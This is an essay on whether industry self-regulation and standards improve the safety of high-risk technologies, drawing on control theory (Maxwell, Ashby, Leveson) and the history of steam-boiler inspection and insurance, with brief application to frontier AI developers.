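# Whether industry self-regulation and standards make high-risk technologies safer

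## What industry self-regulation is and how its effect is judged

Industry self-regulation means that firms jointly set rules for their own conduct and check compliance themselves or through a body they fund. Firms that run dangerous technologies have tried it since the steam boilers of the 1860s, and the largest AI developers now propose it for their own industry. It is hard to find out whether such a scheme makes anyone safer, though easy to find out whether firms have joined. Whether a scheme improves safety depends largely on who measures the danger, who can act on the measurement and how long the correction takes. Engineers call this process feedback, meaning that a measurement of the actual result is used to correct the next action.

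### From a company's promise to a statute

The legal scholar Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, warns against taking the word "self" literally. The legal term implies a collective constraint, from a source other than government, that leads to results firms would not reach if each simply followed the market. A factory with strict in-house quality rules regulates itself only in the everyday sense. Ogus classifies self-regulatory arrangements by how independent they are of government and how much legal force their rules have.

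The loosest form of self-regulation is a single firm's promise, which the firm can rewrite whenever it likes. An AI developer's safety framework starts out as this kind of promise. It is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A trade-association code goes further, because competitors agree on common rules and the association can at least threaten to expel a member. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for the members who fund it. Under supervised self-regulation, a public agency can review, change or overturn the SRO's rules and penalties. Direct state regulation goes further still, with a government agency writing and enforcing the rules.

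Sources label forms of regulation differently, and how they define a label can determine their conclusions. The Professional Standards Councils' *Regulatory Structures* (2021), an Australian guide, uses "co-regulation" for a statute that gives a professional body part of the rule-making or enforcement, as when the Law Society of New South Wales helps administer the law on lawyers there. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of ways to govern AI systems after training, rates several verification methods as blocked under self-regulation because they need a trusted outside certifier. It acknowledges that an industry consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could raise those ratings, but its definition of self-regulation excludes such consortia.

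Ogus gives the usual reasons for a legislature to leave some regulation to the industry: practitioners know the technology better than officials do, they can monitor one another at lower cost, they can amend informal rules faster, and the industry pays instead of the taxpayer. The usual objection is that the same practitioners will write rules that keep competitors out and prices up. Regulatory capture occurs when a rule-maker comes to serve the firms it ought to restrain, and Ogus quotes the economist John Kay as saying that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset". One answer is a public backstop, a state authority that can impose penalties or closure if self-regulation fails. Ogus cites research on advertising and commodity exchanges in which self-regulators became aggressive only when they saw a threat of public intervention.

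### What an auditor can check

A technical standard is a published specification of how a firm must build, run or test a product or process. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they apply at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. The stage matters a good deal for verifying compliance.

A design standard applies to the acting stage. It prescribes, for example, a particular type of valve or grade of steel. An auditor can easily check whether the required valve is installed, but its presence is only indirectly related to the harm that people worry about, and the standard leaves a firm little room to use a better one.

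A result standard sets a limit on emissions, or a time within which everyone must be able to leave a building. It targets something closer to the harm and lets each firm choose how to meet it. But auditors need instruments to check it, and *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a study by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, cautions that monitoring and testing can be costly or too unreliable to prove compliance. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* adds that a firm may technically meet the required number while evading the standard's purpose. A more basic problem is that when a standard simply forbids a catastrophe, an auditor can establish a breach only after the catastrophe has happened.

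A management standard applies to planning. The firm must analyse its hazards, write a plan, train its staff, keep records and revise the plan. Coglianese and Lazer describe food-safety rules of this kind, which require a processor to find the points where it can control contamination, set its own limit for each one and record whether it stayed within them. An auditor can verify that the plan exists, that the records are complete and that the staff followed the plan. But judging whether the plan is any good takes someone who understands the plant nearly as well as its owners do. The National Academies list the lack of such expertise as one of the approach's weaknesses.

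Coglianese and Lazer conclude that management rules work best where firms differ widely and their results are hard to measure. This conclusion is sensible, but it means the rules suit the situations where outsiders have the most trouble telling whether they work. As the National Academies observe, people often call these rules "performance-based". That label is misleading, because a firm can comply in full without achieving any particular level of safety.

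### Shared reputation and the temptation to free ride

Firms accept common rules partly because outsiders can't tell one firm from another. The management scholars Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treat an industry's reputation as a commons, a shared resource that any one firm can damage for all. They cite a study in which one company's drug recall cut the share prices of 50 rivals by 1 percent, and a finding that General Motors lost more from a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the recalling company did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) could likewise devastate its whole industry.

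Every firm benefits when the others follow the rules of a common scheme, but each also benefits from leaving compliance to the others. A firm that does this is free riding, because it shares the reputation the scheme earns without bearing the cost of its rules. The incentive to free ride can be strong.

In a hypothetical industry of ten identical firms, following the industry's safety code costs a firm $4 million a year and lowers its yearly chance of a serious accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. An accident at any firm costs each of the ten $20 million in lost sales and higher insurance premiums.

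| Situation | Yearly cost of compliance per firm | Expected yearly accident losses per firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firm complies | $0 | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| All ten comply | $4.0m | $2.0m | $6.0m |
| Nine comply: each of the nine | $4.0m | $2.8m | $6.8m |
| Nine comply: the tenth firm | $0 | $2.8m | $2.8m |

If all ten firms comply, each saves $4 million a year, but any one of them would do better by dropping out. Complying costs a firm $4 million and lowers its own expected losses by only $0.8 million (four percentage points of $20 million). The other nine firms receive the remaining $7.2 million of the benefit. Whatever the others do, complying leaves a firm $3.2 million a year worse off, so without a penalty none of the ten complies, which is the outcome in the top row.

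A penalty above $3.2 million a year makes breaking the rules unprofitable if the scheme catches every offender. If inspectors catch an offender in only one year out of four, the fine has to exceed $12.8 million. Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that a firm can escape punishment by leaving a voluntary scheme, so a $12.8 million fine works only if membership is worth more than that to the firm. Antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may do to one another, further limits the choice of penalties.

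Some firms have reason to comply even without a penalty. In the example, compliance pays for itself if an accident would cost the firm at least $100 million, either because courts would make it pay damages or because it is so large that it would bear most of the harm to the industry's reputation. This is roughly why big companies so often set up these schemes and tolerate the free riders.

Formal models give similar results, with some variations. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two players developing an AI technology. A binding safety floor slightly above what each would choose alone leaves both better off, though neither would raise its safety level without the floor. Under other conditions in the model, regulation backfires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about customers. If customers can compare firms,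 good conduct by all firms can sustain itself, but if they can't, bad conduct does. A rule that makes defecting cost more than complying removes the bad outcome. Timing may matter too. In the model of drug companies in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), restoring compliance after an industry has nearly abandoned it takes a somewhat larger incentive than maintaining it would have.

### Who joins when nobody checks

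Now suppose the ten firms differ. Some already have a 1 percent chance of an accident, for reasons of their own, and the others have a 5 percent chance. An association offers membership for $0.5 million a year and checks nothing. After an accident, a member can tell courts and regulators that it followed accepted industry practice, which saves it $15 million.

That protection is worth $0.15 million a year to a careful firm (1 percent of $15 million), so the firm stays out. It is worth $0.75 million to a careless firm, which joins. The association therefore attracts the worst performers, even if it acts in good faith. Economists call this adverse selection. If the association instead expels every firm that has not spent the $4 million, careless firms no longer gain from joining. Careful firms may begin to join, because customers and insurers can now tell that a member has spent the money.

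King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the unchecked scheme as a "smoke screen". Without a common code, firms would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. A common code hides those differences by making the firms look alike. King and Lenox also distinguish adverse selection from moral hazard, in which a firm joins the scheme, receives its protection and then makes less effort.

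King and Lenox also describe the view of scholars who think sanctions matter less than economists suppose. These scholars argue that executives dislike having their poor record shown to a room of their peers, and that members may come to share new norms or learn safety practices from one another that also save money. These effects are plausible, and my ten-firm arithmetic leaves them out. But peer pressure still depends on reliable information about which firms are lagging, which a scheme without checks doesn't produce. Lenox's summary of a comparison of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms, fits the economists' account better. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members, while the less successful ones had none. However, four programmes is a small sample, and Lenox himself only speculates that expulsions explain the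 difference.

### Compared with what?

A scheme made an industry safer only if the same firms would have been less safe without it. Nobody can observe how safe they would have been, so researchers have to estimate it.

The crudest way to judge a scheme is to compare members' records before and after it began. If members' accidents fall by 25 percent in the ten years after a scheme begins, the scheme may have had no effect, since new equipment, court judgments, tighter laws or a move to safer products could each have caused the fall. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the chemical industry's overall clean-up mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Even when every member meets a scheme's target, that is weak evidence that the scheme worked if they would have met it anyway. Sullivan, writing as an investment manager in *The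 role of self-regulation*, therefore asks schemes to publish a baseline and a business-as-usual scenario alongside their targets.

Firms outside the scheme make a better comparison. If their accidents fell by 30 percent over the same ten years, the members' 25 percent drop no longer looks like an achievement. But firms choose whether to join, and this self-selection can bias the comparison. A scheme that attracts careful firms will look effective even if it changes nothing, while one that attracts careless firms may look useless or harmful even if it does some good. Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same firms from before the scheme existed and comparing the change in members with the change in outsiders of similar size and risk. They cannot remove it, because a firm may join when its managers have already decided to improve. The comparison is also impossible where every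 firm in an industry belongs to the scheme.

Barnett and King also warn that scholars have often seen an institution, imagined a problem it might solve, and concluded that it does solve it. The remedy is to measure the problem before and after the institution is set up. The choice of problem matters too, because a scheme can protect its members' share prices without preventing any injuries. The measurement should be independent, meaning that whoever makes it neither gains nor loses from the result.

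The effect of self-regulation is even harder to judge when the aim is to prevent disasters, because disasters are rare. Suppose that each of ten firms has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe every year, and that a scheme halves it. The chance of no catastrophe in twenty years is about 90 percent with the scheme and 82 percent without it, so twenty years without one is almost no evidence of whether the scheme works. That record is also statistically compatible with a yearly risk as high as 1.5 percent per firm, fifteen times the risk that the firms started with.

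Evaluators can instead count more frequent events. Everyday injuries are a poor measure, at least by themselves. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) notes that reducing ordinary workplace harm offshore may have little discernible effect on the risk of explosions and capsizings. Near misses, which could have led to a disaster but didn't, are a better measure. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* recommends that regulators and industry collect and analyse them together, but acknowledges that they may not track major accidents closely enough to support a binding target. The counts also come largely from the firms, so a rise in reported near misses can mean that a plant has become more dangerous or that its staff have become more willing to report.

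## How control theory came to explain stability, 1868 to 2011

A feedback loop has four parts: a target, a sensor, a controller and a means of action. In a heated room, the target is the temperature set on the dial, the sensor is a thermometer, the controller is a switch that compares the thermometer's reading with the target, and the means of action is the boiler. In a chemical plant, the target might be a limit on leaks. Inspectors are the sensor, a manager or public agency is the controller, and repairs, fines or closure are the means of action. A loop fails if any part is missing, but engineers learned from steam engines that it can also fail with all four in place.

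### Governors that made engines less steady

A governor keeps an engine's speed nearly constant when the load or steam pressure changes. In James Watt's version, metal balls swing outwards as the shaft speeds up and partly close the steam valve. England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to the lecture slides *Feedback Control*. That year, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of them.

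Maxwell's *On Governors* distinguishes moderators from true governors. A moderator corrects the speed in proportion to the error. If P is the driving power, R the resistance, V the normal speed and F the strength of the correction, the engine settles at V + (P − R)/F. Extra steam therefore raises the speed permanently, though by less than it would without the moderator. A true governor has a second moving piece that keeps tightening a brake while the engine runs too fast and keeps loosening it while the engine runs too slowly, so the piece comes to rest only at the normal speed. In modern terms, as the Clerk Maxwell Foundation explains, a governor responds to the accumulated error as well as the current one, and Watt's device is strictly a moderator.

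Maxwell then asked what happens after a small disturbance. It can grow steadily, shrink steadily, or turn into an oscillation whose swings grow or shrink, and a good governor allows only the kinds that shrink. He wrote the disturbance as a sum of terms of the form e^(nt), where the values of n are the roots of an equation built from the machine's physical properties. The motion is stable if every real root, and the real part of every complex root, is negative. For a governor designed by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, this gives the condition

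(F/M + Y/B) · (Y/B) > G/B

Here M is the inertia of the engine, B the inertia of the governor's moving piece, F its sensitivity to an error in speed, G the force with which it brakes the engine, and Y the friction that damps its motion.

Raising G makes the governor more powerful, but it can violate the inequality. Stronger settings on Jenkin's machine corrected the speed faster, but past a certain point the governor began what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. His remedy was to increase Y by hanging a weight in a thick liquid.

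Maxwell could not solve the general problem. For a governor that combined two designs, he found two conditions necessary for stability but could not show that they were sufficient. Engineers had already built and used this governor. Edward Routh found the general criterion for stability in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent one in 1895.

### Delay and a faulty sensor

A much simpler loop shows the same trouble with arithmetic that anyone can check. Let x be a plant's deviation from safe operation, with zero as the target. In each period it changes according to

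x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d) + w

where k is the strength of the correction, d is the delay in periods, and w is a constant push towards danger, such as pressure to postpone maintenance.

Suppose first that there is no push, that x has stood at 10 for two periods, and that k is 1.2. With no delay, the deviation goes from 10 to −2, then 0.4, then −0.08, and is soon negligible. With a delay of one period, it goes from 10 to −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1, and the swings keep growing. The sensor is accurate and the controller responds strongly, but each correction is based on a reading one period old, so the second correction responds to a deviation that the first has already removed.

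The loop is stable for k between 0 and 2 when d = 0, between 0 and 1 when d = 1, and between 0 and about 0.62 when d = 2. In general, the upper limit is 2·sin(π/(4d + 2)). For long delays it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, so a slower controller must make weaker corrections to keep the loop stable.

Suppose d = 0, k = 0.5 and w = 1, and the plant starts at zero. With an accurate sensor, x settles at w/k, which is 2. If the sensor shows only a fifth of the deviation, the correction for any given deviation is a fifth as strong, and x settles at 10.

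| Period | True deviation, accurate sensor | True deviation, faulty sensor | Reading on the faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Eventually | 2.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

In the last row, both plants end up with a reading of 2, so a manager who sees only the readings can't tell the safe plant from the one that is five times further into danger. Both loops are also stable, which means that x settles, but it may settle at a bad value.

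A manager who knew about the fault could cancel it by raising k to 2.5. But if someone later fitted an accurate sensor and left k at 2.5, it would exceed the limit of 2 and the plant would start to swing.

In Maxwell's terms, this controller is a moderator. Adding a correction based on the running total of past readings makes it a governor. With suitable settings, the governor would return x to zero even with the sensor that shows only a fifth of the true deviation. But with a sensor that always reads 3 units too low, it would settle where the reading is zero and the true deviation is 3.

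### Wiener, Ashby and requisite variety

The mathematician Norbert Wiener extended the study of such loops to living things in *Cybernetics* (1948), a title taken from the Greek for "steersman". He had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, where too strong a correction makes the gun overshoot, and he saw the same pattern in patients with an injured cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more wildly as they reach for an object. Wiener also drew attention back to Maxwell's paper, which few people had read for decades.

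The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby tried to establish what all regulators have in common. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) defines cybernetics as the science of control and communication "in the animal and the machine". He describes regulation as keeping a few essential variables within limits while the outside world varies. Someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell whether the day is hot or cold, because the air conditioner has blocked that information. By the same reasoning, a steady temperature record alone doesn't show whether the regulator worked well or the weather was mild.

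Ashby's proof in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* uses a game played on a table of outcomes. Player D, the source of disturbance, picks a row. Player R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. R wins if the outcome is *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

R can always win this game by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Ashby then considers larger tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so each of R's moves gives a different outcome against every row. With nine rows and three columns, R can keep the outcome constant for at most three rows before having to reuse a column, which brings in a new outcome. At least three different outcomes must therefore occur. With r rows and c columns, the minimum is r/c.

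*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V is variety on a logarithmic scale, E is the essential variables, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as a tortoise's shell absorbs blows. The law suggests that an association whose only responses are a warning letter and expulsion will struggle with members who can go wrong in fifty ways.

But the law depends on the rule against repeats within a column. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a limited tautology and argues that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. One of Ashby's exercises supports this complaint. A butler has whisky, gin and sherry, and does not know which of three guests is coming. Mr A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs B gin or brandy, and Mr C red wine, brandy or sherry. Two drinks are enough, because sherry suits both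 men. Similarly, an emergency shutdown can deal with dozens of different faults. Variety matters most where no all-purpose response exists, or where it is so expensive that nobody dares to use it.

### Does a good regulator have to be a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that anyone who wants to regulate a system must first model it. In their setup, a disturbance affects a system S and a regulator R, and the states of S and R together determine an outcome Z. They count regulation as successful when Z has the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter.

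The proof starts with a regulator that, for some state of the system, sometimes chooses a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would reduce the scatter of outcomes, so this regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each state of the system. If several responses lead to that outcome, the simplest optimal regulator always picks the same one, because choosing among them at random adds needless complexity. Its response is then a fixed function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call such a function a model.

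Few critics of the Good Regulator Theorem object to its mathematics. John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, says the original paper has "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) points out that a regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model. In *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2024) adds that a regulator that gives the same response whatever the system does would also count. The theorem also defines success strangely, since a regulator succeeds if outcomes vary little. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a living room at 350°F, which would meet this definition.

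The theorem also assumes that the regulator has exact information about the state of the system. As Richard Kennaway argues in a comment on Harwood's post, an ordinary thermostat doesn't, because it senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome, but not the weather. Conant and Ashby had claimed that their result covers this case, because information about the disturbance still reaches the regulator through the system. Harwood replied that the loop could be drawn as a series of time steps. That removes the circularity from the diagram, but the thermostat still doesn't measure the weather. A reader who works on European AI law tried applying the theorem to the EU's regulators and found that the same assumption failed, since no official has perfect knowledge of what AI developers are doing.

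Several researchers have tried to repair or extend the theorem. Wentworth shows that a regulator must store a model if it has to make optimal decisions, receives information in stages, must store as little as possible, and may later face many problems that depend on different facts. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues define regulation as keeping a system and its surroundings within an acceptable range. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them. This covers every successful regulator, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer who attributes them. Neither result supports the claim that whoever regulates an industry well must have a detailed model of it.

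### Measuring the outcome itself

Conant and Ashby thought that sensing an error was an inferior way to regulate. They gave the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but the blood has to cool first. Ordinarily, nerves in the skin detect the cold air, and the cow warms itself before its blood cools. Regulation that responds to the cause can in principle be perfect, but some error always remains when the regulator has to sense the error itself. The idea is attractive for preventing industrial disasters because the first error detected can be the accident itself.

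In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) showed that when a machine's properties drift slightly from their design values, a regulator can keep its output exactly on target only if it receives feedback from the regulated variable and contains a model of whatever generates the disturbances and the changing target. *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976) followed in the journal *Automatica*.

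The "model" here can be very simple. If the disturbance is a constant push, like w in the worked example, a running total of past errors is enough. Once the errors stop, the total stays at a value that reflects the size of the push, so the controller keeps cancelling it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares this with the Conant-Ashby theorem, where a model is only a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses, whereas Francis and Wonham require a part inside the controller that reproduces the dynamics of the outside signal.

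The internal model theorems also make stricter assumptions. The 1975 proof covers only linear systems and small changes of specified types. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) extends the idea to systems with a finite number of states, but still assumes that regulation is perfect, that the whole system is internally stable, and that the controller can detect the outside signal through the error. No institution regulates perfectly, so the theorem doesn't establish what a safety agency must do to achieve a tolerable result. It does explain why a regulator that senses only causes is fragile.

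The discussion of Harwood's post gives the example of a robot that works out its position by counting the turns of its wheels. When the wheels slip, the robot keeps its estimated position on course while its true position drifts away. A safety scheme that checks only paperwork has the same problem. Plans and training records contribute to safety and are worth checking early, but someone also has to look at leaks and near misses, or nobody will notice that the plans have stopped working.

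### From machines to organisations

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, applied Ashby's ideas to companies in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). His viable system model divides any lasting organisation into five functions. Operating units do the work, and a coordinating function keeps them from disrupting one another. A third function allocates resources and holds the units to account, a fourth monitors the outside world, and a fifth sets policy.

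Beer added a separate audit channel. Senior managers can't take in everything that happens on the factory floor, so they rely on summaries from unit managers, which always leave something out. Auditors bypass the unit managers and inspect the work directly through occasional spot checks and site visits. In the worked example, the audit would be an occasional accurate measurement showing that a reading of 2 really means 10. But Beer's auditor still belongs to the organisation and reports to its management. The evidence for his model consists mostly of case studies. The most ambitious trial, in Chile's nationalised industries, ended with the military coup of 1973 before anyone could judge it properly.

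In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the staff can't cope with the workload, or operations stop being safe. In his account, managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the boundary of safe operation, even if nobody decides to be reckless.

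Rasmussen also explained why the drift can go unnoticed. A plant with several layers of protection keeps running when one layer fails, so the person who skipped a check sees no bad result and skips it again. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and Rasmussen attributed the accident to sensible-looking decisions by people who could not see how their choices combined. His account is persuasive but hard to test, because the boundary is much easier to locate after an accident than before one.

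Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, turned this line of thought into a method of analysis in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) and the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats an accident as a failure to enforce limits on how a system behaves, whether or not any component broke. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the process it controls and a way to observe that process. Leveson draws control loops at every level from the machine operator up to the legislature, with instructions passing down and information passing up. She places industry associations and insurers at the same level as public agencies.

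One case in her book is the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, which killed seven people and made about 2,300 ill in 2000. The province had stopped testing municipal water in its own laboratories a few years earlier, and no law required private laboratories to report bad results to health officials. The laboratory, which acted as the system's sensor, detected the bacteria but told only the utility. The utility's manager, who had a reason to hide the result, told health officials that the water was fine.

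Leveson's method also benefits from hindsight, because an analyst can describe almost any past accident as a broken control loop, so fitting old cases is only weak evidence that the method would prevent new accidents. It does make people ask where each measurement goes, which is what needed asking at Walkerton.

### What "external" feedback means

In control theory, a stable system can supply its own feedback, so the theory doesn't support the argument, sometimes made, that an industry can't regulate itself because stability requires external feedback. A thermostat contains its own sensor, and the cow keeps its blood warm with its own nerves and brain. The theorem by Virgo and colleagues explicitly covers systems that regulate their own internal state, and Francis and Wonham require feedback from the regulated variable but set no condition on who owns the sensor. In all this work, the controller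 must get information from outside itself, because a controller that relies only on its own expectations has no feedback loop. A firm that counts its own leaks accurately and acts on the count meets that requirement.

The case for an outside checker also assumes that the people who take or pass on the measurement gain from a low reading. Unlike a thermometer, a plant manager may get a bonus or keep a job because of a low reading. To test whether such incentives distort measurements, economists later changed who chose and paid the auditors of factories in India. Outsiders can have these incentives too. An auditor who depends on the firm for next year's contract is not independent, and a public inspector may prefer to avoid conflict.

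Independent measurement also fixes only part of the feedback loop. In the worked example, correction is too weak because inaccurate measurement makes the controller respond to only a fifth of x. The equations are identical if the sensor is accurate but the firm bears only a fifth of the harm and responds accordingly. A better auditor can correct the measurement but not the firm's weak incentive, which requires a penalty, a liability rule or someone else with the power to act.

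Outside checks are also usually slower, and delay can matter as much as bias. If an accurate report arrives 20 periods late, k must stay below about 0.077 to keep the loop stable, so with w = 1 the deviation can't settle below 13. That is worse than the 10 that the plant reached with a prompt sensor showing a fifth of the true value. Real inspectors can use a better rule that allows for corrections already under way. Still, the arithmetic supports Beer's combination of frequent readings by people on the spot and occasional independent checks that those readings are accurate.

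A deeper objection is that people, unlike machines, react to being measured. Technology & Statecraft's *It's Cybernetics All The Way Down* (2026) lists the problem of steering something that reacts to being steered among the questions underlying the early research. Wiener doubted that his methods would help the social sciences much, partly because observers there disturb what they observe. Volkswagen later provided an example with diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

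In Ashby's three-by-three game, R could always get the winning outcome, *a*, because D moved first and R saw the move. A regulator that publishes a fixed rule moves first. If R commits to column α and D wants R to lose, D can always choose row 1 or row 3, and the outcome is never *a*.

Most firms are not trying to cause accidents, and their reactions can also help. Unlike a steam engine, a plant manager can anticipate an inspection and may well repair a valve because of it. Unannounced inspections make use of this, since a firm that doesn't know what the inspector will look at, or when, can't prepare for that check alone.

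## Private codes and insurers for steam boilers, 1866 to the 1930s

For most of the nineteenth century, American law required inspectors to check the boilers of passenger steamboats but barely regulated those in factories and sawmills. On land, an insurer and later a society of engineers filled part of the gap. Boilers therefore allow a rough comparison of public inspection, private inspection and hardly any inspection.

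A working boiler holds water far above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure keeps it liquid. If the shell tears, the pressure drops, much of the water turns to steam at once, and the steam can throw pieces of the boiler hundreds of feet. The danger grew as engines became more powerful. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the typical pressure at 30 pounds per square inch (psi) in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890.

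| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 170 | 259 |
| 1889 | 180 | 304 |
| Early 1900s | 300–400 | 400–500 |

The Hartford Steam Boiler company compiled the 1880 and 1889 counts, largely from newspaper reports. The 1880 count appears in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* and the 1889 count in the company's *The Locomotive*. The last row comes from the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Century Jurisdiction*. The number of boilers was also growing quickly, so the rising totals don't show that the average boiler became more dangerous.

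### Steamboats and the Act of 1852

Congress first required boiler inspections on steamboats in 1838. The inspector's only pay for the work was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection, and the law didn't specify what he should look for. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, describe many of these inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent and find no effect of the law on explosions.

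The U.S. Congress set up a much stricter system in the Steamboat Act of 1852. Government inspectors had to test every passenger steamer's boilers at least once a year by filling them with water and pumping up the pressure. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails this test usually leaks instead of exploding. A new high-pressure boiler of the standard size could work at up to 110 psi and had to withstand 165 psi in the test. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, because crews sometimes held valves shut to get more speed. A steamer that failed inspection could not get the papers it needed to carry passengers. The government also took over the cost of inspections from the owners.

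Langlois and colleagues measured the act's effect on the western rivers, using explosions per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew. The rate was falling steeply before the act, from 101 in 1830, the worst year, to 9 in 1840 and just under 6 in 1851. They credit gradual improvements in machinery, including a pump that kept feeding water to the boilers while a boat stood at the dock. They projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the act.

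| Year | Actual explosions per billion person-miles | Projected without the act |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 1856 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The act appears to have cut explosions to 77 percent below the projected rate in its first year and 42 percent below it in 1860. The gap narrowed because the projected rate kept falling while the actual rate didn't. These figures depend on the projection, and other changes in the 1850s may account for part of the gap. Still, an inspection law with a real test and penalties seems to have worked where the law of 1838 had failed.

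Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* lists ferries, tugs, towing boats and all steamers under 150 tons as exempt from the act. The act also made manufacturers stamp their boiler plate, but according to Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, it set no penalty for a false stamp. Congress added a fine and a prison term in 1872, and five years later the inspection service began testing the plates itself.

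Meier, a boiler maker, calculated that travel by steamboat was seventeen times safer in the decade to 1888 than around 1860. His figures include every kind of accident, so they are a poor measure of the effect of boiler inspection. In 1860, a single collision on Lake Michigan caused 300 of the year's deaths.

### An insurer that inspected

Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* reported in 1869 that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water, and that state supervision on land was so weak "as almost to amount to nothing". One of the worst factory explosions had already happened in Hartford, Connecticut. It instantly killed nineteen of the Fales & Gray company's 300 workers, according to Scholars Collaborative's *1854 Boiling Over*.

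Three years later, young Hartford businessmen formed a club to discuss science, and boilers became a regular subject. Several of them helped found the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. According to the company, now called HSB, the club's members had reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer, and that insurance would both persuade owners to accept inspection and guarantee its quality.

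The guarantee works because the insurer pays for its own mistakes. Suppose a crack raises a boiler's chance of exploding in the next year from 0.1 percent to 5 percent, and the policy pays $10,000. If its inspector misses the crack, the insurer's expected claims rise by $490. An inspector paid by the owner under the 1838 law would have lost nothing by missing the crack, but might have lost a customer who paid him $5 if he reported it.

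Hartford sometimes did more than inspect boilers. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869) reports a case in which it examined a ruptured plate and paid for the repair. In 1889, Hartford's inspectors found 105,187 defects, classed 8,420 of them as dangerous and condemned 478 boilers. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper, says that inspections lowered claims relative to premiums and that spending less on inspections risked a disproportionate rise in losses. Nuclear insurers later used a similar incentive by tying premiums to safety ratings.

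But an insurer has an incentive to prevent losses only up to the limit of its policy. If an explosion does $250,000 of harm and the policy pays $50,000, the insurer bears a fifth of the loss and has reason to spend too little on preventing it. Hartford also could not shut down a boiler it condemned. It could refuse to insure the boiler, but the owner could keep running it uninsured.

Many owners never bought insurance. Meier counted 1,985 explosions in country districts between 1886 and 1896 and 157 in cities and towns, although the cities had far more steam power. The country boilers drove sawmills, farm machinery and oil wells. From 1890, the boiler makers' trade association repeatedly asked state legislatures for inspection laws. It failed every time because legislators thought the laws would burden the people who made and bought such boilers. Meier complained that "those needing the inspection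 most opposed it most violently". Private inspection reached the owners who were willing to pay for it, and they probably ran safer boilers anyway.

### The crack nobody could see

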